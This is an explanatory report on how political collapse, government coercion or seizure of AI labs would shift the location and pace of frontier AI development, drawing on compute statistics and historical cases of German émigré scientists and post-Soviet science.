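# National collapse, expropriation of AI labs and the location of frontier AI development

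## What frontier AI development needs and where it is done

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Only a handful of companies do it, and nearly all of them are American: OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI (earlier xAI), which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one capabilities index, and every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since it is based in London and Epoch lists it under both the United Kingdom and the United States. The main challengers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are Chinese.

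Much of frontier AI development happens in one country. If that country broke down politically, if its government seized or coerced the companies, or if someone destroyed the data centers and chip factories, the effects would depend first on what a lab needs to do its work. It needs chips, data centers with power, researchers, the weights and code of its models, capital, paying customers, and courts that enforce contracts. These differ enormously in how easily they can be moved across a border, how easily a state can seize them, and how long they take to replace.

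### Chips, data centers and power

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, a widely used chip from the American designer Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which has the newest national shares, estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63 percent of new compute from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China's absolute total is much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much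 Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two separate methods, but claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates 4.6 million, including about 1 million that Chinese firms rent abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

Ownership is more concentrated still. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each of the five labs was using in December 2025:

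| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

That adds up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total (the ratio is rough because the two counts are separate). Epoch AI points out that the remainder includes a lot of compute the top labs are not using, and a lab that lost its supply could try to outbid other customers for it. But most of that compute is also in the United States. If 72 percent of the world total has gone to the US and 10 percent to China, about 18 percent, or 3 million H100-equivalents, is left for Europe, Japan, the Gulf and the rest of the world. Even if the five labs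 took over all of it, they would have only half of what they were using.

Chips are easy to transport and valuable enough to smuggle. Epoch AI estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of all the compute there. People can also use chips that are in another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 Epoch study, cautions that a cluster's location does not establish who uses it, because customers reach many of these machines over the cloud.

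A functioning state can easily seize chips. They sit in a limited number of buildings, so large that Epoch can follow their construction on satellite images, and a few companies own most of the chips. A government that can order those companies to cut off a customer does not need to enter the buildings.

As for replacement, the stock of AI compute grows so fast that losses matter less than one might expect. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Suppose the stock doubles every $D$ months and a fraction $f$ of it vanishes while the factories keep to their schedule. New production makes up the loss after

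$$t = D \log_2(1+f)$$

months. For the whole American share, $f = 0.72$, and a doubling time of seven months, that is five and a half months. Growth in sales has been slower lately: Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, puts it at 2.5 times a year since 2024, and with $D = 9$ the answer is seven months. This is a floor, and probably a low one. It takes for granted that the chip factories survive (one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip), that somebody can still pay, and that powered buildings stand ready for the new chips. A country that had to rely on its own factories would wait far longer. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, on Epoch AI's estimate, mainly for want of advanced memory chips.

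Data centers and their power supply cannot move. The consultancy BCG (2026) puts data center capacity of all kinds at over 50 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2025, against 31 in China and 12 in the European Union. OpenAI was drawing 1.9 gigawatts by then, up from 0.6 a year earlier. A rich customer can therefore add more than a gigawatt in a year where builders are already at work, but if OpenAI moved to the EU, it would need about a sixth of the EU's capacity. Smaller sites also take time to expand. Epoch expects Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia to grow from 170 megawatts in November 2026 to 351 in early 2028.

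Sources disagree about whether power or chips set the tighter limit. BCG lists access to affordable energy among the biggest bottlenecks. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* treats energy as secondary because a country needs the power only once it has the chips, and it predicts that the US will find enough. That argument holds for a country with a large grid but is much weaker for a small one that wants to take in a lab at short notice.

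### Researchers, weights and code

AI researchers can move to another country if they can get a visa, and many already have. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of top researchers take their first degree in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. Presumably, then, many researchers in American labs have already moved country once and have another country they could go to.

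A government can take researchers' passports, but it gets their tacit knowledge, the know-how that people and teams have never written down, only if they keep working willingly. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a nationalized Chinese lab that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. Researchers are also the slowest input to replace, because universities need years to educate one and do not teach the experience a team gains from building several frontier models together.

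Model weights, by contrast, are easy to move. They are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Stanford HAI's report implies that Grok 4, a SpaceXAI model from 2025, has nearly 90 times the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model, or just under 3 trillion. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 3 terabytes, which fits on a portable disk or can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in 40 minutes. Once a copy is abroad, no court order can bring it back. A state that seizes a copy deprives the owner of the weights only if it also finds every other copy.

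A model's weights lose value quickly because better models come out within months. The expertise and experimental results used to build the model keep their value longer. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab that lost its weights but kept its people and their experimental results would not have to repeat most of that work. A thief with only the weights would have one finished model but would know little about how to build the next one.

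Code is as easy to move as weights, but it may not run on the chips available in the new location. BCG notes that most production AI code written for Nvidia's chips would need rewriting for Huawei's. A lab that fled to a country without access to American chips would have to do that rewriting.

### Capital, customers and law

Frontier AI development needs very large sums of money. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and in the first nine months of the year Anthropic raised $95 billion and OpenAI $122 billion. Money can cross borders in seconds when the law allows it, though a government can freeze it just as fast. Raising that much outside the United States would be harder. BCG puts the 2025 capital spending of China's top technology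 companies at $63 billion, against more than $400 billion for the American ones. Governments do not spend on this scale either. Segal gives $3.3 billion for US federal nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025, so a state that took over the labs would face costs far beyond any research budget it has run. Investors can lose interest even in calm times. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest round and got $11 billion.

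Customers provide a growing share of the funding. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $81 billion in October 2026. Epoch estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Customers abroad can keep buying from a lab that changes country, since it sells over the internet, but a lab that left the US against the government's wishes would risk losing its American customers.

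All of this depends on a legal order. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute, so their access to it depends on contracts, which are tied to many others. BCG counts more than $1.5 trillion in deals since 2024 among American labs, chip designers, cloud companies and investors, and warns that a default or supply disruption at one of them could spread quickly to the rest. A company that left the country would come under different courts and would have to persuade its lenders, landlords and suppliers to trust them. No company has yet had to do that with obligations of this size.

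### How far the others trail

If American work stopped, developers elsewhere would continue from the level of the models they already had. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with a range of four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours recently estimated the gap at six and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that it may widen to nine months as Chinese labs contend with export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

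*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. A gap of a few percent can still amount to a lag of several months. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, a difference of 5 percent. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 146.8 in April, so the 5 percent gap corresponded to a lag of nearly eight months. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because the error ranges of DeepSeek-V3.2 and o3 overlap.

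Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, were about four months behind the best closed models between January and June 2026. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this figure and the seven-month average partly describe the same models, over different periods. If the world suddenly lost access to the closed American models, people with enough chips could still use open models about as good as the best models of a few months earlier.

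Using such a model is much easier than building its successor, and China's progress in building models is hard to interpret. Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from 7-fold (Epoch's national shares) to 16-fold (the Institute for Progress). At 3.3-fold growth a year, that is a lead of 20 to 28 months, yet Chinese models are only about seven months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes much of the difference to what it calls drafting, in which Chinese labs distill American models, copy methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy similar training data for less. ChinaTalk estimates that without a leader to follow, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

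### Coercion, takeover and collapse

Discussions of political risk to the labs often mix up three conditions of a government.

A state may function well and still be hostile to its AI labs. In that case it coerces them through bans, blacklists, compulsory orders and export controls. The labs keep their property but lose some of their freedom to use it.

A government may take over the labs by expropriation or purchase. The Cairo Review describes formal seizure as the far end of a scale that starts with reporting duties and moves through a government say in releases to priority access for the military. A government that seizes the labs has to pay and keep the staff, buy chips and supply power, while one that only forbids things does not.

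Or it may be unable to govern: it cannot enforce law, pay its debts or keep basic services running across its territory.

Coercion and takeover both need a strong state, with officials who carry out orders and companies that expect punishment if they disobey. If a company tries to ship AI servers abroad, a hostile government can have customs officers stop them at the port. After a takeover, the state owns the servers and decides where they go. Collapse is the absence of such a state. No customs officer is on duty, and the owner may ship the servers out if thieves or a local militia do not take them first. Collapse removes the legal barriers to leaving, but it also removes the courts, payroll banks and reliable electricity that a lab needs if it stays.

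The conditions can follow one another, or hold in different parts of a country at once. A failing government may well act against companies while it still can, and a few soldiers are enough to occupy a data center. But running a frontier lab there would require nearly everything such a government has lost.

### Pace and location

Any of these cases could change the pace of frontier work, meaning how fast the best model anywhere improves, or its location, meaning which country the best models come from. Either can change without the other. If every American lab lost half its compute, progress might slow while the best models still came from the United States. If one lab moved abroad with its staff and cloud contracts intact, its work would change location but might continue at nearly the same pace.

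An AI company's location can be ambiguous because its legal home, researchers and chips may be in different countries. For example, a Chinese lab may rent American chips in a Malaysian data center. A hostile home government can act against the company and its staff, but the chips are under the host country's jurisdiction.

If American work stopped outright, leadership would pass to China. Chinese labs are six or seven months behind and would catch up in about that time at their present speed, but they would probably need longer because they would have nobody left to follow. The frontier would stand still until they caught up, then advance more slowly than before, at the Chinese labs' own unaided rate. The Institute for Progress expects about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027 to consist of chips designed in the United States, so their hardware would suffer too.

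## Germany, 1933 to 1945: the loss of scientists and the loss of buildings

Before 1938 Germany had more Nobel laureates than any other country, especially in physics and chemistry. The United States then took the lead. The economist Fabian Waldinger says in an LMU interview, *Science is always best when international collaboration is involved*, that German universities have never caught up. He thinks the emigration of Jewish scientists was one of several causes.

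The Nazi government drove out Jewish scientists from 1933 on, and Allied bombers destroyed university buildings during the Second World War. Economists can measure the two losses separately, and comparing them gives some idea of whether a country's lead in research depends more on its people or on its buildings.

### The dismissals

On April 7, 1933, 67 days after taking power, the Nazi government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. German professors were civil servants, and the government used the law to dismiss anyone with a Jewish grandparent, along with communists and other political opponents. At first it spared people who had held their posts since 1914, had fought in the First World War or had lost a father or son in it. It withdrew those exemptions in 1935. After annexing Austria in 1938, it began dismissing scientists there too.

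More than 1,000 academics lost their jobs, and they were better than average at their work. An essay about Waldinger's research, *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, quotes his figures for three fields:

| Field | Share of scientists dismissed | Their share of top-journal papers before 1933 | Their share of citations to papers from before 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64% |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
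| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

The dismissed scientists' share of citations in physics and mathematics was far above their share of papers, so a few very influential people must account for many of those citations. Eleven of the scientists in Waldinger's data were Nobel laureates, among them Albert Einstein, Max Born and Fritz Haber.

The best record of where the scientists went covers chemists. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) traces 93 chemists who lost university posts in Germany and Austria. Twenty-six found work in the United States and 26 in Britain, while most of the rest went to Latin America, Turkey, Palestine and other parts of Europe. Britain was often the first choice because it was closer and its universities were keen to hire the most prominent chemists. Gertrud Kornfeld, a photochemist from Berlin, failed to find a post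 in England, went to Vienna on a fellowship and then moved to the United States, where she worked for Kodak.

Some American employers also rejected émigré scientists. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish. Physicists had more luck. Princeton took in Einstein, John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner, and émigrés such as Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe were central to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

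### Scientists against buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) treats the dismissals and the bombing as natural experiments. Some departments lost nobody in the dismissals and others lost up to 60 percent of their professors, and these losses had little to do with factors such as how many committed Nazis a department had. Bomb damage was even closer to random, because Britain's air force flew mostly at night, aimed at whole city centers, and got only about a fifth of its bombers within five miles of their targets. Waldinger could therefore compare departments with heavy and light losses, and follow what their scientists published until 1980.

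The table gives his results. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely output varied.

| | Loss of scientists | Loss of buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run effect of losing 10% | 0.2 standard deviations less output | 0.05 standard deviations less output |
| Duration | At least until 1980 | Temporary; bombed departments were doing better than others by 1970 |
| Top-journal papers lost | 9,576 (33.5%), 1933–1980 | 1,028 (5.7%), 1944–1980 |
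| Citations lost | 191,920 (34.6%) | 22,194 (6.4%) |

Waldinger concludes that the dismissals did about nine times as much damage to German science as the bombs, counting both the size of each loss and how long it lasted. In the short run, losing scientists did about four times as much damage as an equal loss of buildings. The bombed departments may have ended up ahead because they rebuilt with newer facilities.

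The German departments declined mainly because they could no longer hire people as good as those they had lost. Leading scientists attract other good scientists, and losing one in the top 5 percent cut a department's output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations in the long run, compared with 0.2 for an average scientist. The dismissed scientists' own papers, 1,181 in top journals between 1933 and 1980, account for about an eighth of what the departments lost. The colleagues who stayed apparently went on publishing about as much as before, though doctoral students in mathematics did suffer, as Moser and colleagues note in their account of Waldinger's earlier work.

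The totals come from comparing departments, so they could overstate or understate the national damage. If a gifted young physicist who would have gone to Göttingen in 1936 took a post at an undamaged German department instead, the comparison would show a loss at Göttingen and a gain at the other department, although Germany had lost nobody. The totals would then be too high. But if Nazi rule lowered the quality of every department equally, the comparison would not detect it.

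A reader of the *Bombs, Brains, and Science* essay asks whether the effect would have been as large if the same scientists had died of disease. When a department expels its best people for political reasons, potential recruits see that it might treat them the same way. If this deterred recruits, some of the lasting damage came from the expulsion policy rather than from the loss of the scientists. Comparing the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings cannot separate these two causes.

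### What the United States gained

Moser and colleagues studied the effect of the émigrés on American invention, using patents because chemists patent much of what they invent. They sorted American patents from 1920 to 1970 into the patent office's technology classes and kept the 166 classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists had patented. In 60 of these, at least one émigré to the United States held a patent. They compared these 60 with the other 106, in which only other German or Austrian chemists had patented.

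Then they counted patents by American inventors, leaving out the émigrés' own. In the émigré classes the yearly average rose from 149 patents per class before 1933 to 287 afterwards. In the other classes it rose from 218 to 249. The first group gained 138 and the second only 30, so the émigré classes gained about 108 more. A regression refines this subtraction:

$$P_{c,t} = \alpha + \beta\,(E_c \times T_t) + \gamma X_{c,t} + \delta_t + f_c + \varepsilon_{c,t}$$

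Here $P_{c,t}$ is the number of patents by Americans in class $c$ and year $t$, $E_c$ is 1 for an émigré class, and $T_t$ is 1 once the dismissals have begun. The term $\delta_t$ absorbs whatever is common to all classes in a year, $f_c$ absorbs whatever is permanent in a class, and $X_{c,t}$ holds controls such as the age of the class and the number of patents by other foreigners. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra patenting in émigré classes, which with all controls is 75 patents per class and year, or 31 percent of the average in the comparison classes.

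The obvious objection is selection. The émigrés may have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, and their classes were indeed four years younger on average than the others. To deal with this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, including chemists who never came to America. These people had chosen their research before they knew they would have to leave, so they can hardly have picked it for its prospects in the United States. After 1933, Americans produced 57.8 more patents a year in these classes than in the rest. But a class where a dismissed chemist had patented was only 34 percentage points more likely to become an émigré class. If the émigrés caused the whole difference, the effect of an émigré class must be

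$$57.8 / 0.339 \approx 170$$

patents a year, an increase of 71 percent.

This is more than double the first estimate. Moser and colleagues think American antisemitism may be the reason, since it kept émigrés out of the most promising fields and so hid some of their effect. They add that measurement error in the simpler estimate could explain some of the gap, and that the second method measures the effect only in classes that émigrés entered because dismissed chemists had worked there before. The results weaken most when they allow each class its own pre-1933 growth trend. Many of the yearly effects then lose statistical significance, though the years taken together still show an effect. It seems safe to say that the émigrés increased American invention, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

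The increase came from newcomers to these fields, while established American inventors did not become more productive. An extra 58 inventors entered each émigré class per year, and 44 of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. The dismissals thus had their effect through recruitment in both countries, as German departments became less attractive to good young scientists and the émigrés drew young Americans into their fields.

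However, the effect on American patents did not peak until the 1950s and early 1960s, more than 15 years after most of the émigrés had arrived.

### The victors' share

Germany lost scientists after 1933, when a strong government turned on them, and again after 1945, when it had no government and the victors took many of those who were left. The United States brought over more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians under Operation Paperclip between 1945 and the end of the 1950s. The best known was Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The US Army hired him and more than 100 of his colleagues, and shipped enough parts for about 100 V-2s to the United States. It kept the team together and moved it to Huntsville, Alabama, in 1950. Von Braun's group went on to develop the rocket that launched the first American satellite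 and the Saturn V that took astronauts to the Moon.

The Soviet Union took German specialists by force. On October 22, 1946, its troops and security police rounded up more than 2,000 of them in the part of Germany it occupied and put them on trains east with their families. The rocket engineers among them, led by von Braun's former assistant Helmut Gröttrup, helped the Soviets launch V-2s and build a copy. But Soviet officials housed many of these engineers on an island in a lake, kept them away from the secret work of Soviet designers, and sent them home in the 1950s.

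The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in October 1957, almost four months before the United States. Its chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, had capable engineers who learned what they could from the V-2 and the Germans, then continued without them. A state can therefore get a good deal of tacit knowledge from people who did not choose to work for it, if it has experts who know what to ask and can use the answers. If the United States collapsed and foreign governments competed for its AI researchers, China would be better placed than most countries to learn quickly from a small number of them.

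### How far this carries over to AI

The recruitment effect is the best reason to think the German experience applies to AI. Germany had fewer than 400 physics professors in 1931, and a handful of them drew students and colleagues from around the world. Frontier AI development is similarly concentrated in a few organizations. If the US government drove away an American lab's leading researchers, it would probably lose many future recruits as well, and a lab in another country might gain them.

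The finding that the remaining colleagues were unaffected probably does not apply to AI labs. A professor in the 1930s could finish a paper after a colleague had left. Training a frontier model takes a large team whose members depend on each other's work, so a lab that suddenly lost some of them might well be delayed, at least until others had learned their jobs.

The comparison is weakest for equipment. Bombs severely damaged two institutes at the University of Cologne, and *Bombs, Brains, and Science* puts the damage claims, in 2011 dollars, at about $300,000 for chemistry and a little over $800,000 for applied physics. The five big American technology companies now invest more than the two claims combined every minute. It is hardly surprising that science could recover from losing laboratories this cheap.

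Waldinger's estimates for separate fields do not settle how much equipment mattered. He found no clear difference between the effect of bombing on chemists, who need laboratories, and on mathematicians, who can work without them. Buildings may have mattered little even to chemists, but the sample for each field is small, so he could easily have missed a real difference.

More recent evidence suggests that the kind of equipment matters. Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler studied scientists whose laboratories suffered disasters, and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2021) reports that those who lose only generic equipment recover quickly, while losing specialized equipment does more lasting harm. AI chips are generic in this sense, because a lab can continue its work on other chips of the same model. A lab that lost a data center would presumably recover once it could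 rent or buy another. If the chip factories kept running, they might replace even the whole American stock of chips within months. But the factories are highly specialized, and nobody could replace them the way Cologne replaced its laboratories.

Waldinger also measured partial losses, and a department with a tenth less space can put two people in an office. His four-to-one ratio is weak evidence about the effects of destroying all of a country's compute, because a lab with no chips cannot train a model, however good its researchers are.

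The need for compute also limits where researchers can go. Einstein could continue his work at Princeton with an office and a salary. A country that took in OpenAI's staff would have to provide more than a million AI chips to keep them at the frontier. Émigré researchers would probably go where the chips were, or keep using American chips from abroad for as long as the US government let them.

Scientists may also be slower to leave than the German case suggests, because most of those who left Germany had lost their jobs and were in danger. Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that, after the Russian invasion, 22 percent of top universities had suffered physical destruction and scientists were publishing about 10 percent fewer papers. Only about 5 percent of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. That share must be low partly because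 Ukraine has barred most men of military age from leaving, but a government that took over AI labs might well restrict travel too.

All this evidence concerns the location of research much more than its pace. Germany produced thousands fewer papers, but neither study of the dismissals measures how many the world lost. Recruits who avoided Göttingen may have done equally good work at Princeton. The American gain also doesn't show how soon displaced AI researchers could make a new host country competitive. The émigré chemists had their greatest effect after more than 15 years, partly because they had to find jobs and draw newcomers into their fields. An AI team that moved together and had chips waiting could start much sooner, and would need to because Chinese labs are so close behind.

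## The Soviet Union after 1991: what happened to its scientists

Unlike Nazi Germany, which drove its scientists out, the Soviet Union lost most of its own because the money ran out. When it dissolved in December 1991, it had about 1.7 million researchers, one of the largest research systems in the world, and was among the leaders in theoretical physics, mathematics, nuclear weapons and rocketry. The central government had paid for about 97 percent of this research, and roughly three-quarters of it was related to defense. In *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*, Dezhina and Graham (2002) call the fall in science funding that followed the steepest in modern history.

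### Who left and who stopped working

Their figures for Russia, the largest of the successor states, show how fast the money went and how the staff followed:

| | 1991 | 1992 | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State spending on civilian science, % of GNP | 1.03 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Same, % of federal budget | 7.43 | 2.62 | 1.96 | 1.80 | 1.58 | 2.15 |
| Research staff (1990 = 100) | 86.3 | 78.9 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 44.9 |

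As Russia's economy shrank, federal spending on civilian science fell about fivefold. Institutes used what was left for wages and utilities. The US National Academies published the accounts of the Ioffe Institute, a leading physics institute in St. Petersburg. Salaries rose from 25 percent of its spending in 1991 to 65 percent in 1995, while research and equipment fell from 40–50 percent to 5–7 percent.

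Scientists' pay ranked tenth among eleven branches of the Russian economy. Directors rented out rooms and let people who earned their living elsewhere stay on the staff list as "ghost members." By one anecdotal estimate, only about a tenth of researchers worked full time in science.

Estimates of how many scientists emigrated from 1993 to 1996 range from 7,000 to 40,000. The science ministry counted about 2,000 permanent departures a year until 1996 and fewer after that. Its count excluded people on foreign contracts, who numbered another 4,000 to 5,000 a year by 1997. Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that for every scientist who went abroad, ten left research for other work inside Russia. Many emigrants also gave up science. About 70 percent of the earliest emigrants, who were mostly well known, continued their research careers, but only 20 to 40 percent of those who left in 1992 and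 1993, when the outflow peaked, did so.

Physicists and mathematicians made up more than half of the emigrants in those two years, and biologists about 30 percent. Later, as foreign demand for physicists fell, biologists and programmers became the typical emigrants. Inside Russia, the Academy of Sciences, where most basic research took place, had lost 6.5 percent of its 1991 researchers by 1993, while industrial institutes had lost 31 percent and universities 35 percent, according to government estimates cited in *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011).

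### The mathematicians who came to America

Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* identifies 12,224 Soviet mathematicians who had published before the collapse. Of these, 1,051 emigrated, including 336 to the United States and 122 to Israel. Fewer than one in ten left, even though foreign universities wanted mathematicians and their work needs hardly any equipment.

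The Soviet scientists who moved to the United States had been exceptionally productive. They had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 8.1 for the Soviets who stayed home and 6.7 for Americans.

To find out what their arrival did to American mathematicians, Borjas and Doran used an accident of the Cold War. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and had specialized in different fields. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, yet in integral equations there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one, and in statistics only 0.06. After 1991, then, some Americans suddenly had many strong competitors and others had almost none. The study compares them with the regression

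$$y_{it} = \phi_i + \phi_t + \gamma X_{it} + \theta\,(T_t \times \text{Index}_i) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of papers that American mathematician $i$ published in year $t$, and $\phi_i$ and $\phi_t$ control for permanent differences between mathematicians and for effects common to everyone in a given year. $X_{it}$ is experience, and $T_t$ is 1 from 1992 on. The index measures how closely the mathematician's fields before 1990 matched those of the Soviets. Its simplest version is a correlation, where 1 means a perfect match.

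With that version, $\theta$ is −0.13, so an American with a perfect match published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with no match. Over the 17 years to 2008 that comes to 2.2 fewer papers, and the average American published 6.8 in that time. Borjas and Doran describe this as a loss of about a third for the average American, which seems too strong because hardly anyone came close to a perfect match. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation was 0.63.

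The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, though. The quarter of American mathematicians whose work was most like Soviet work also wrote about a fifth fewer papers that reached the top tenth by citations. Young mathematicians suffered most. If their university hired an émigré, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to move to another university, usually a worse one, and many stopped publishing. Only the Americans who wrote papers with émigrés seem to have escaped the decline in top papers.

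Borjas and Doran predicted from earlier careers that the existing American mathematicians would publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published 8,875. The émigrés added 371, which left the total 236 short of the prediction. A second method, covering the years to 2008, gives a surplus of 284 a year. Neither the shortfall nor the surplus is statistically distinguishable from zero. The émigrés' papers apparently replaced American ones and added few or none to the total.

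The most likely reason is that the number of research jobs hardly changed. Doctoral mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help bring Soviet mathematicians into American universities, and all 54 refused. A decline in the popularity of Soviet-style fields probably doesn't explain the effect, because it remains when the regression allows every field its own ups and downs, and because losses among the ten countries with the most mathematicians tended to be larger where more émigrés arrived.

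This finding covers only American output. The effect on world output depends on what the émigrés would have done at home. They averaged about 1.3 papers a year before 1992 and 1.6 afterwards in America, while the average for mathematicians who stayed fell from about 0.6 to 0.45. Moving may well have saved work that Russia would have lost. But the comparison is biased in the émigrés' favour, because the study counts people as émigrés only if they published after 1992, whereas those who stayed include everyone who stopped publishing.

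The world also gained access to what Soviet mathematicians already knew. The share of American citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled, and even papers from before the collapse drew more attention. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) found that research teams grew faster in fields where the Soviets had been strong, presumably because there was more to know. Evidence from mathematics may understate what émigrés can contribute in some other fields, because Ganguli's study of Russian émigrés in the United States found that those in chemistry and the life sciences did more to spread ideas than those in physics and mathematics.

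### Five hundred dollars a scientist

In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced that he would give $100 million to keep Soviet science alive. His foundation began with emergency grants of $500 in cash, about a year's salary; some scientists were earning $7 a month. To get the money out within four months, the foundation gave a grant to any applicant who had published three papers in listed journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions, such as a 1992 income of no more than $1,000.

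The eligibility rule lets Ganguli measure the grant's effect. Suppose two similar physicists each published two papers in 1992 and one earlier paper. The first physicist's earlier paper came out in 1988, so she qualifies, while the second's came out in 1987 and misses the cutoff. If the first publishes more than the second after 1993, the grant is probably the reason.

Many people who qualified never applied, so the share of scientists with a grant rises by only about 15 percentage points at the cutoff. The average number of papers from 1994 to 1997 rises there by 0.4. If the grants account for the whole jump, each must have produced about

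$$0.4 / 0.15 \approx 2.7$$

papers. The full regression gives a smaller figure, 1.9 papers, compared with an average of 1.7 for scientists just below the cutoff. By 2002 the gain had reached 4.8 papers. Grants also kept people in research: half of the scientists just below the cutoff published anything between 1998 and 2002, and a grant raised that share by 40 percentage points. Ganguli puts the cost at about $100 per additional paper.

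These are surprisingly large effects for a single payment. The estimates rest on the 15 percent of scientists whose position at the cutoff decided whether they got a grant, so they are less precise than they look. They also apply to scientists with modest publication records, not to the most published. A simpler comparison of everyone just above the cutoff with everyone just below it, whether or not they were funded, finds 20 percent more papers a year among those above. Only about a quarter of those just above the cutoff received a grant, so this result is compatible with a very large effect on the recipients. Ganguli's revised version, published in 2017, again finds that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff.

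The grants did the most to keep people working in science outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other ways to earn a living. In Moscow, the grants instead reduced emigration by 32 percentage points among scientists who were still publishing. According to Dezhina and Graham, almost a quarter of recipients surveyed in 1995 thought the foundation was preventing emigration, but by 1998 nearly all thought it could at best delay departures. Even the longest grants lasted only two years and didn't pay for expensive equipment.

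Other foreign donors soon joined in. Vladimir Fortov, a former head of Russia's main basic research fund, estimated that foreign money funded about half of Russian basic science in 1995. The foreign share of all Russian research and development funding rose from zero in 1992 to 16.9 percent in 1999.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay

Western governments worried more about Soviet weapons scientists than about Soviet mathematicians. A nuclear or biological weapons expert who earned a few dollars a month might sell his skills to a hostile state or a terrorist group, possibly without leaving home. To prevent this, the United States and other donors set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow in 1994. It paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, project by project, often with foreign colleagues.

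By 1996, the International Science and Technology Center had reached more than 12,000 scientists and engineers in five countries. That year, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* judged the center a success and recommended that the US government continue funding it until at least 2003. But the grants did not necessarily cover a scientist's full working time, and nobody could be sure what scientists did with the rest of their time.

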